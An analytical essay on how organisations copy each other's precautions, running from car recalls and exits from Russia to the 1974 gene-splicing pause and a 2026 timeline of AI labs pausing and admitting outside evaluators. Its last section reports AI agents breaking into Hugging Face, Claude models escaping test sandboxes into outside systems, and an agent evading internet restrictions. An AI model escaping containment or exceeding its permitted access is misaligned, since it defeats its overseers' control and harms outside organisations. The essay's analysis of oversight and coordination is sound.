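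George Ball and colleagues studied nearly five decades of car recalls in the United States and found that about three-quarters came in clusters. The carmaker that issued the first recall in a cluster lost up to two-thirds more on the stock market than those that followed. A carmaker that knows of a fault therefore has a reason to wait for a rival to issue a recall first, much as a household may wait to evacuate until leaving no longer stands out. Some of the clustering could have another cause, such as several carmakers buying the same faulty part.

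### Policies that change little in practice

An organisation can also copy a policy without following it, which Meyer and Rowan (1977) called decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many departments, programmes and procedures because laws, courts, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a well-run organisation. Using accepted techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", whether or not the techniques work. A government that locked down because its neighbours had done so could also have wanted to appear responsible and avoid claims of negligence.

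A standard procedure may slow work down or suit some cases badly, and strict enforcement would put these problems on record. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore keep the procedure, check compliance only lightly and leave staff to solve problems informally. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat but avoid collecting cure rates. As a result, organisations in the same industry can have nearly identical structures but work very differently.

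Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where outsiders can't easily judge results. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school taught someone badly. Safety is also hard to judge, because a plant with no accidents may be careful or lucky. Published safety policies could therefore spread quickly among chemical or AI companies without changing much about how those companies operate.

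Their paper made an argument without measurements, but Andrew King and Michael Lenox later measured something close to it. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to improve safety and reduce pollution. King and Lenox reported in 2000 that members in the United States improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. The programme didn't punish members who ignored it. The result gives no sign that the promise helped, but it doesn't show that joining made companies perform worse, because those with poor records may have had the most reason to join.

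Decoupling, the gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, matters for peer effects because organisations mostly see each other's announcements. A press release is more like a neighbour saying she intends to evacuate than like her car leaving the drive.

### Leaving Russia in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within two weeks many of the best-known Western companies had said they would leave Russia or stop selling there. BP announced on 27 February that it would give up its stake of nearly 20 per cent in the Russian oil company Rosneft, and Shell followed the next day. Apple stopped sales on 1 March, Visa and Mastercard suspended their services on 5 March, and McDonald's, Coca-Cola and Starbucks all announced suspensions on 8 March. Withdrawal was partly a protest but also a protective action, since it reduced a company's exposure to sanctions, seizure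 of its property and boycotts.

The dates look like a cascade, but they would look much the same if each company had been responding separately to the war. Governments were adding sanctions almost daily, and the British business secretary had raised concerns with BP's chief executive before BP acted. DiMaggio and Powell would call this government pressure coercive.

There is some direct evidence that companies watched each other when deciding whether to leave Russia. Davis, Li and Miyano (2024), in *Peer conformity and competition shape how business managers evaluate withdrawals from Russia*, interviewed an analyst at a Tokyo consulting firm who had been flooded with questions from Japanese companies about what others were doing. They also describe the Japanese clothing chain Uniqlo, whose chairman first defended staying in Russia by saying that clothing is a necessity of life, then reversed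 the decision after a backlash on social media.

In a May 2022 experiment to isolate the effect of peers, Davis and colleagues showed 2,100 Japanese managers different news about what other firms were doing, then asked whether Japanese businesses should withdraw from Russia. Managers who read that firms from several countries had withdrawn were more likely to support withdrawal, and the effect was larger among those whose own firms did business abroad. News that Chinese firms were still selling and producing in Russia reduced support, cancelling out the increase from news of the withdrawals.

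The researchers also expected managers to be more supportive if they learnt that other firms had left to protect their reputations, but support fell. When managers explained their views, more of them mentioned deterring Russia, business risks and the threat of secondary sanctions (penalties on firms that trade with a sanctioned country) than mentioned reputation. Support may have fallen because a departure made for appearances gives little information about how risky it is to stay. That would fit the idea that managers treat their peers' decisions as evidence. But few managers may want to admit that they care about appearances, and Uniqlo's reversal suggests that some do. The managers were also giving opinions about Japanese business in general, without having to close any operations.

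*Stakeholder activism and foreign firm exit from Russia in 2022*, by Knorre, Kuchakov and Skougarevskiy, uses Russian ownership records for every firm to study which companies left. The Yale School of Management published a list of Western companies with business in Russia and what each had done about it. Knorre and colleagues estimate that being on the list raised a company's chance of exit by 12.7 percentage points, roughly doubling the pre-war rate, which implies a rise from about 12 to about 25 per cent. They compared changes in exit rates across groups of firms, which accounts for lasting differences between listed and unlisted companies. This method is less able to separate the list's effect from other pressure that arrived at the same time, since journalists and customers were already asking about the famous companies that Yale named.

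Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of publicity more than the effect of copying. Each company could see from the list what its peers had done, but everyone else could also see which companies had stayed. Sending the list privately to chief executives would have separated the two effects.

### How many really left

*Current Challenges for German Business in the Russian Market* reports that, by mid-April 2022, Yale had counted about 600 large international companies that had left Russia and about 130 that remained, so about 82 per cent had left. Yet Knorre and colleagues found that the Western-owned firms that exited in all of 2022 accounted for only about a quarter of Western firms' output in Russia.

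Decoupling explains at most some of this gap. A company that closed its shops but kept its Russian subsidiary counts as withdrawn on one measure but not the other, and selling a factory takes longer than announcing a sale. Different lists also cover different companies. The Kyiv School of Economics' *22nd issue of the weekly digest on impact of foreign companies exit* covered about 1,200 large corporations and reported that almost half were still deeply involved in Russia in September. Davis and colleagues report that 34 per cent of the 169 Japanese subsidiaries the school tracked had left or halted business by April 2023.

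To measure copying between firms, a researcher could start with LeaveRussia, a database that FREE Policy Briefs (2024) used to chart withdrawals from Russia. In April 2024 it held 3,342 firms and the date each announced its decision. It includes major global companies and firms that made a statement or appeared in the media on the issue, so a small firm that quietly carried on is likely to be missing. Because the dates are those of announcements, the database is a better record of what firms could see each other say than of what they did.

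### The cost of leaving and the gain from staying

BP was one of the first companies to move to leave Russia and took one of the largest losses, a charge of about $25 billion in its accounts for the first quarter of 2022. Leaving cost almost nothing for companies that sold little there. *It Pays For Companies To Leave Russia* (2022), by the Yale team behind the list, argues that investors rewarded withdrawal. The researchers graded companies by how completely they had pulled out and compared shareholder returns across the grades, then repeated the comparison by region, company size and industry. The comparison can't show that leaving caused the better returns, because a company with little to lose in Russia could both leave easily and suffer less from the war.

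Staying could also be profitable. The Kyiv School of Economics reported that BMW, Nissan, Hyundai and several other vehicle makers had halted production, while the Chinese carmakers Haval, Geely and Chery planned to continue and take the market share their competitors had given up. If five carmakers each have a fifth of a market, and the customers of any that leave spread evenly among the rest, the remaining carmakers have a quarter each after one leaves, and the last has the whole market after four leave.

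In such a market, each departure makes staying more profitable for the companies that remain. This is the reverse of simple threshold models, and closer to the case of residents who stay behind to guard against looters. A company follows if the risk and disapproval of staying rise faster than the profit. They probably did for a European brand in March 2022, but a Chinese carmaker had much less to fear from European customers. Beckert (2010) points out that research in DiMaggio and Powell's tradition has paid more attention to how organisations become alike than to how they diverge. The Russian car market is an example of how watching peers can lead companies to diverge.

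### The recombinant-DNA pause of 1974

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learnt to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed it after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, rang him to object.

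By the end of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had published a simple way of putting foreign genes into bacteria, which meant many more laboratories could soon do such work. In a July 1974 letter in *Science* and *Nature*, Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off from two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other was splicing in DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses.

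Laboratories observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American research in the field, issued binding rules for the laboratories it funded.

The people who moved first were the best placed to do the experiments, which probably made the letter more persuasive, because nobody could suspect them of trying to hold back rivals who were ahead. They were also well informed about the technique and widely admired, which are reasons to copy someone under any of the theories above. Moving first delayed some of their projects by several months, but they had no factories to write off and could carry on with the rest of their research.

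Rival laboratories had little to gain from continuing their work, because the main reward in academic biology is credit for publishing first. A laboratory could not have claimed that credit without revealing that it had broken the pause. A carmaker that stays in Russia, by contrast, earns its profits whether or not anyone approves.

It is hard to say how much of the restraint was due to peers. Every laboratory read the same letter, so there is no comparison group. The laboratories also relied on similar funders and knew that legislators might step in if the scientists didn't. A biologist might have complied out of worry about the experiments, respect for Berg or fear of losing a grant, and the behaviour would have looked the same in each case.

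Once commercial rewards were in sight, researchers didn't always follow even binding rules. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to clone the rat gene for insulin, a hormone that drug companies wanted to make in bacteria. The team used a carrier for the gene that the National Institutes of Health hadn't yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and they still published that year.

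## Whether the evacuation findings carry over to AI developers and governments

The biologists who paused their gene-splicing work in 1974 had little money at stake, whereas companies that build AI compete for customers and investors. If an AI system showed signs of serious danger and one developer stopped work, others might follow, as households sometimes follow a neighbour who leaves, or they might carry on and take its customers. The best-known argument about how people would respond to such signs is about embarrassment and has little to do with money.

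### The missing fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He starts with the students who sat through the smoke. He thinks they stayed because they feared looking foolish, and that people in this position mistake their fear for doubt about the danger. In his view, smoke coming under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, but the alarm removes the fear of looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

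He then argues that no event will do this for AGI. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People can also explain away any particular sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they mostly learnt that a machine can play chess without general intelligence. And researchers tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and that work will be hard until AGI arrives.

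Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for an undeniable sign will wait until it is too late. He suggests a test for those who say the timing is too uncertain to act on. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50 per cent can imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and that everyone agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, their uncertainty was about other people and not about AGI.

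The experiments support the first part of this argument better than the rest. People do hesitate to act when others are present, but embarrassment is only one possible reason, and at Brown University most people whose companion kept working didn't leave when the alarm sounded. The claim that no sign of AGI will ever settle the matter is a forecast that smoke experiments can't test.

### Concern without an alarm

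In her 2021 reply, Grace argues that hardly any danger has an alarm of the kind Yudkowsky describes, and that people become concerned anyway. Worry about gene splicing began with a few scientists and grew despite opposition from others. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and its report seems to have led several countries to ban the chemicals. But smaller groups must already have been worried enough to investigate.

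She thinks people usually work up to action in steps. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says yes, and a third goes to look. A person who speaks up or leaves early risks their reputation, but makes it less embarrassing for the next person to do the same. Eventually the people outside form a group that others can join without standing out.

Grace's examples can't show how well this works, because they wouldn't include a danger that nobody ever took seriously. Alarms may also be rare, and their absence may do great harm. Grace herself suspects that people will act together on AI too late.

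Experiments partly support her claim about early movers. At Brown, people were more likely to leave if their companion walked out, though they gave up nothing by leaving. Events since 2021 also fit the claim. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas Yudkowsky had expected heads of major research groups to dismiss such worries right up to the end. No single event had proved the danger, but talking about it had become respectable. The three companies went on building more capable systems, so fear of looking foolish can't have been the only thing keeping them from stopping.

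Grace also doubts that people in groups are ashamed of fear in particular, since they find it just as hard to wear a cape in public or correct a professor's equation, and neither looks fearful. She suggests, as one alternative, that walking out is an implicit bid for the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. In that case, saying that you are leaving only because you are unreasonably cautious should make it easier to leave, whereas it should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear. This would be easy to test in a room with an alarm and an actor, but nobody seems to have done it.

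### Remedies

Grace lists 16 ways to free people from this kind of paralysis. Several give people a reason for caution that doesn't depend on their own courage. A university dean who requires everyone to leave when the alarm rings doesn't have to feel awkward each time. Similarly, an AI company could set limits before anyone is under pressure and give someone the authority to halt a project that exceeds them. Other remedies make it easier to voice a worry, such as having someone go first, responding kindly, and talking in pairs before speaking in a large meeting. She also recommends building an alarm by agreeing in advance on a measure of risk and on what each party must do when it reaches a given level.

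The evacuation evidence is strongest for the effects of authority and preparation. Official warnings predicted leaving at least as well as neighbours' departures did, and the Kamaishi children ran a route they had practised. In a filmed experiment that Grace describes, people who had ignored an alarm responded very quickly when a person in a vest told them to go. But an authority can be wrong, as officials were when they guided some residents to Kamaishi's disaster prevention centre. Grace accepts that an institution's alarm about AI might be no more accurate than anyone else's judgement.

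Relying on small groups has less support, because groups of three usually failed to report the smoke. The participants were strangers, though, and friends or close colleagues might do better.

She also suggests describing a danger in a new way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, had the least potential in every demographic group. Talking about jobs might therefore win more attention, but people worried about jobs may ask for retraining or a tax on automation, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

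Another remedy is to let the concern become one political side's cause, so that its supporters back each other up. Grace expects this would make it harder for everyone to agree in the end. In the United States the issue has not clearly divided the parties. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump, while only 7 and 6 per cent thought so about immigration.

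### Do people misjudge how worried others are?

Pluralistic ignorance requires a gap between how worried people are and how worried they think others are, so a survey has to measure both to detect it. No published survey seems to have done so among AI company staff in general or among the public.

The closest evidence is a pair of 2024 surveys reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. About 125 people took the survey for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, and about 250 took the one for effective altruists, members of a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. Participants gave their own views and then predicted their community's.

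The effective altruists overestimated how much others cared about AI. On a five-point scale of how promising AI risk and existential risk were as causes, they predicted an average of 4.43, but the actual average was 3.84. Similarly, most of the alignment researchers didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. Roughly two-thirds of them supported pausing or slowing AI development.

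This is the opposite of the smoke-filled room, where each student presumably thought the others were calmer than they were. AE Studio recruited on two online forums where AI risk is a constant topic, so participants may have mistaken the loudest views for typical ones. Members of a product team at an AI company, where worry might seem disloyal, could easily underestimate how worried their colleagues are.

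Outsiders also get conflicting signals about what AI researchers think. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similar at 5 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports medians of at least 5 per cent for four wordings of the question, including one with a median of 10. Yet *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10), misinformation (9) and jobs (7). Eighty-seven per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

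The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But a researcher who reads only about the 3 per cent would conclude that colleagues are relaxed, while one who reads only about the median would think they are alarmed. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their survey dates from the summer of 2024 and had a response rate of under 8 per cent.

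People also judge what others think from the people around them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event, when asked the same kind of question, put the chance of catastrophe at 50.5 per cent on average, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers in 2023. Anyone who took that audience as typical of AI researchers would badly overestimate how worried researchers are.

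Some experts who appear calm may really be calm, perhaps because they haven't come across the arguments for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how familiar they were with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources. Of those who knew the idea better, 29 per cent expected future AI to be a mere tool without goals of its own, against 41 per cent of those who knew it less well. But experts who were already worried may have read more about the arguments.

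In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, but half expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards. Those who expected this may have thought that few others wanted regulation, or that companies and politicians would ignore a majority that did. Telling people how many others want regulation could help only in the first case. In Mozambique, correcting people's underestimates of support for social distancing made no detectable difference, on average, to how much they distanced.

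### Two games between developers

A household that leaves a flood zone is safer whatever its neighbours do, and its leaving doesn't usually make staying more profitable for them. A developer that pauses alone gives up sales, may hand its rivals an advantage, and is still exposed to the risks of whatever they build.

Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each choose whether to pause or continue. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, and a developer that pauses alone gets 0. The outcome depends on the payoff for continuing alone. The table lists Alpha's payoff first, then Beta's.

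| What they do | If continuing alone is worth 2 | If continuing alone is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Alpha pauses, Beta continues | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Alpha continues, Beta pauses | 2, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Both continue | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Alpha chooses first, Beta sees the choice, and continuing alone is worth 2. If Alpha has paused, Beta gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it pauses. If Alpha has continued, Beta gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so it continues. Alpha can work this out in advance, so it is choosing between 3 and 1. It pauses, and Beta does too.

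If continuing alone is worth 4, Beta does better by continuing even after Alpha has paused. Alpha can foresee this, so it continues and both get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

Pausing visibly therefore helps only when continuing alone is worth less than pausing together, but in that case it helps a great deal. If the two had to choose at the same moment, Alpha should pause only if it thinks Beta is more likely than not to pause. If Beta pauses with probability *p*, Alpha's expected payoff is 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from continuing, and these are equal when *p* is one half. If one moves first and the other can see it, the second no longer has to guess.

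A fire alarm of Yudkowsky's kind would remove embarrassment but leave Beta's gain of 4 untouched. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, distinguishes a fire alarm, a sign that people widely agree means AGI is near, from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot could change the payoffs. Suppose that having the market to itself is worth 5 to Beta, that an accident would cost it 20, and that it puts the chance of one at 5 per cent. Continuing alone is then worth

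5 − 0.05 × 20 = 4

If an incident raises Beta's estimate to 15 per cent, continuing alone is worth 2, and Beta will follow a pause. The tipping point is an estimate of 10 per cent.

Alpha's pause might raise Beta's estimate of the danger. A company that gives up revenue has presumably seen something worrying, just as a neighbour who works for the coastguard and evacuates may have heard a later forecast. But Beta may suspect that Alpha's new system wasn't ready, or that Alpha has fallen behind and wants everyone else to slow down. A pause by the leading developer would be harder to dismiss, like the pause that leading gene-splicing researchers called for in 1974.

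These payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The lockdowns of 2020 probably resembled the game in which a player does better by following, because a country that locks down while its neighbours stay open keeps importing infections. The Chinese carmakers that planned to take over their competitors' share of the Russian market were closer to the game in which a player does better by not following. So states may be less ready to copy a pause in AI development than they were to copy each other's lockdowns.

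### Secrecy, small numbers and a disputed danger

Anyone on the street can see a neighbour loading a car, but a company can train an AI system in a data centre without its rivals knowing. Rivals mostly see announcements, and organisations often adopt policies they don't follow. Seeing more wouldn't always help. In a 2013 model of a race between AI teams, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger increased as teams knew more about each other's capabilities, because teams that knew the race was close had more reason to skimp on safety.

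There are also far fewer AI developers and governments than households in an evacuation. If one household in 100 refuses to evacuate, it mainly endangers itself, but a refusal to pause by one of five leading developers may endanger everybody, and it weakens the other four's reason to stop. The outcome can depend on a single chief executive or head of state, so average effects from thousands of households are a poor guide.

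A hurricane arrives within days, and afterwards everyone knows whether the warning was right, whereas AI risks may build up over years without a date by which people must decide. People also disagree about whether AI poses any serious danger, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments made by speakers on each side. Some say that people are complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, and that losing control of a superintelligent system would leave no second chance. Others attribute talk of extinction to status anxiety among prominent men who are used to being the cleverest in the room. Someone who believes this will take a rival's alarm as a sign of status anxiety rather than of danger.

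### Conditional commitments

When continuing alone is worth 4, Alpha could still get Beta to pause by making a binding promise to pause if and only if Beta does. Alpha then doesn't risk pausing alone, and Beta can't have the market to itself. Beta has to choose between both pausing, which gives it 3, and both continuing, which gives it 1.

The promise works only if Alpha can tell whether Beta has paused. If Beta only pretends to pause, it gets 4 if nobody finds out and 1 if Alpha finds out and resumes work. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 3 Beta would get by pausing once *d* is above one third. Inspectors would therefore not have to catch every violation, but they would have to catch far more if the prize for getting ahead were larger. With a prize of 10, cheating is worth 10 − 9*d*, and the chance of detection would have to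 exceed seven in nine.

Two developers that have each promised to pause if the other does can still wait for each other indefinitely, so they also need an agreed trigger. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in 2023, in a scheme they call coordinated pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They resume only when they have adequate safety measures. Alaga and Schuett point out that such an agreement between competitors could break competition law.

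A government can avoid much of this difficulty at home by making a pause compulsory for every developer it regulates, so that none of them gains by continuing alone. The problem returns between countries, because no higher authority can compel them to pause and a data centre is hard to inspect without its owner's consent. The wording of the promise also matters when there are more than two parties. If five states each promise to pause only when the other four do, any one of them can block the pause. If each requires only three others to pause, the pause can survive one refusal, but the state that refuses gets the whole advantage of continuing alone.

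## Who followed whom after the AI warning signs of 2026

In 2026 several AI developers stopped or delayed some of their work, and their chief executives began calling for everyone to go slower. The dates show who announced what first, but they don't prove that any company followed another, because the companies were also reacting to the same accidents.

### Safety plans and safety institutes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company would need before going further. OpenAI published a similar plan in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In a statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic welcomed safety commitments from more than 16 companies and described its own policy as the first of its kind.

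Government requests, as well as imitation, could explain this pattern. The British government requested such plans before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to write them at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had promoted the idea from the start, and in December 2025 it published a list of the elements the plans shared. Companies that answered the same request with METR's ideas in mind would write similar plans even if none of them had read another's.

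Copying is more plausible in the case of national AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs in the same week in November 2023, Japan opened one in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea had theirs by the end of that year. Governments worried about AI could have done many other things, so they probably didn't all come up with the same kind of body, under nearly the same name, independently. In February 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and four months later the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. The new US administration explains the American change at least as well as Britain's example does.

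### Anthropic's changing conditions

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer hold back unless it had a significant lead over competitors. By June it had offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would always refuse.

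In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic had changed from a household that would leave unprompted to one that would leave only after all the others. Its peers seem to have mattered, because Anthropic made its conduct depend on theirs, but they influenced it by not pausing. A company that pauses alone loses more when competitors are close behind.

### The summer of accidents

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations.

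An accident at a rival company is a sign of the danger itself, like smoke, so a company that takes precautions after one isn't necessarily following its peers. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and on 31 August Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. If those weeks had already passed by then, Anthropic must have stopped before OpenAI's announcement. Both companies had also had their own accidents. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in one of its training runs got around restrictions on internet access. None of these pauses is good evidence that one company copied the other.

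The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 people at leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The letter warned that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

A public list of names can show people that others are worried, which the students in the smoke-filled room failed to do for each other. Anyone at these companies who was privately worried could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors were too. To find out whether early signers prompted others to sign, a researcher would need to know when each person signed and which team they worked in. Even then, a team might have signed on the same day because they had all received the same email, rather than because they influenced each other.

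### Twelve September

The best candidate for a peer effect began on Saturday 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face attack had pursued targets that nobody had given them. Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to them.

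Amodei proposed three steps, which did not include halting training. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting "employee-like access" to check whether they kept their safety commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits. Finally, governments would try to agree on limits with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did.

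*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia didn't join the call either, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. He said a company unsure of a product's safety shouldn't release it.

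METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been public for 17 days, or 408 hours. If three other lab heads had each spoken at a random hour in a period that long, the chance that all three would speak in the nine hours after Amodei's essay would be (9/408)³, or about one in 93,000. Unless they had arranged it beforehand, the essay must have prompted them to speak when they did.

Amodei's essay may not have changed minds at OpenAI. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" there in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's concern seems to have come from the shared event, or from its own part in it. The essay could still have made it easier to voice that concern in public, much as a neighbour's departure makes leaving less embarrassing. Amodei may not have moved first. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety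 gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he wrote after researchers had left his company and warned publicly about the technology.

Altman's promise on evaluators is stronger evidence that Amodei influenced him than is his agreement about pace. Nothing about the Hugging Face attack suggested giving evaluators employee-level access, but Altman promised it the same day Amodei proposed it.

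### Promised access and actual access

Outsiders had already worked inside these companies. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and published the results in March. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study METR did with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic on whether AI models could begin operating without permission inside the companies that built them. The pledges of 12 September would change practice only if they led to more outside involvement than this.

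On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to its systems. On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the assessors' own statements.

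| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Set questions, such as whether training encourages models to work against their developers |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data or model architecture | Agreed separately for each assessment, without the staff messaging system |
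| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may ask for redactions. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI's arrangements are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo's team will stay for four months. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

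The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this was the main job Amodei gave evaluators. Anthropic's record is also mixed. The first evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, on the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

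So OpenAI's practice has differed somewhat from its pledge, at least in this first phase. It is also unclear how much Anthropic influenced that practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* connects the programme to an accord the company had signed at the White House, not to Altman's promise. At about the same time, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also had a long relationship with METR and a serious accident of its own to answer for. Even if Amodei had written nothing, it would probably have let in more outsiders this autumn than before, though perhaps not as many as it did.

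### A delay that no accident caused

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment.

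This makes the delay a better test of peer influence than anything in September. If a rival had put off a training run soon afterwards, the two companies would not have been responding to the same accident.

It was also a real sacrifice, if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half the lead of a company that is three months ahead. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, although smaller research projects have continued.

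The delay is modest relative to the company's speed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would still get about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did the year before (2 × 46/52).

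Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The blog does accept that something was delayed, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including two on 9 November.

The October prospectus gave rivals five weeks' notice of Anthropic's delay. No other developer seems to have announced a similar delay by early December. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases don't show that Google was exploiting the delay, because companies prepare such models over many months.

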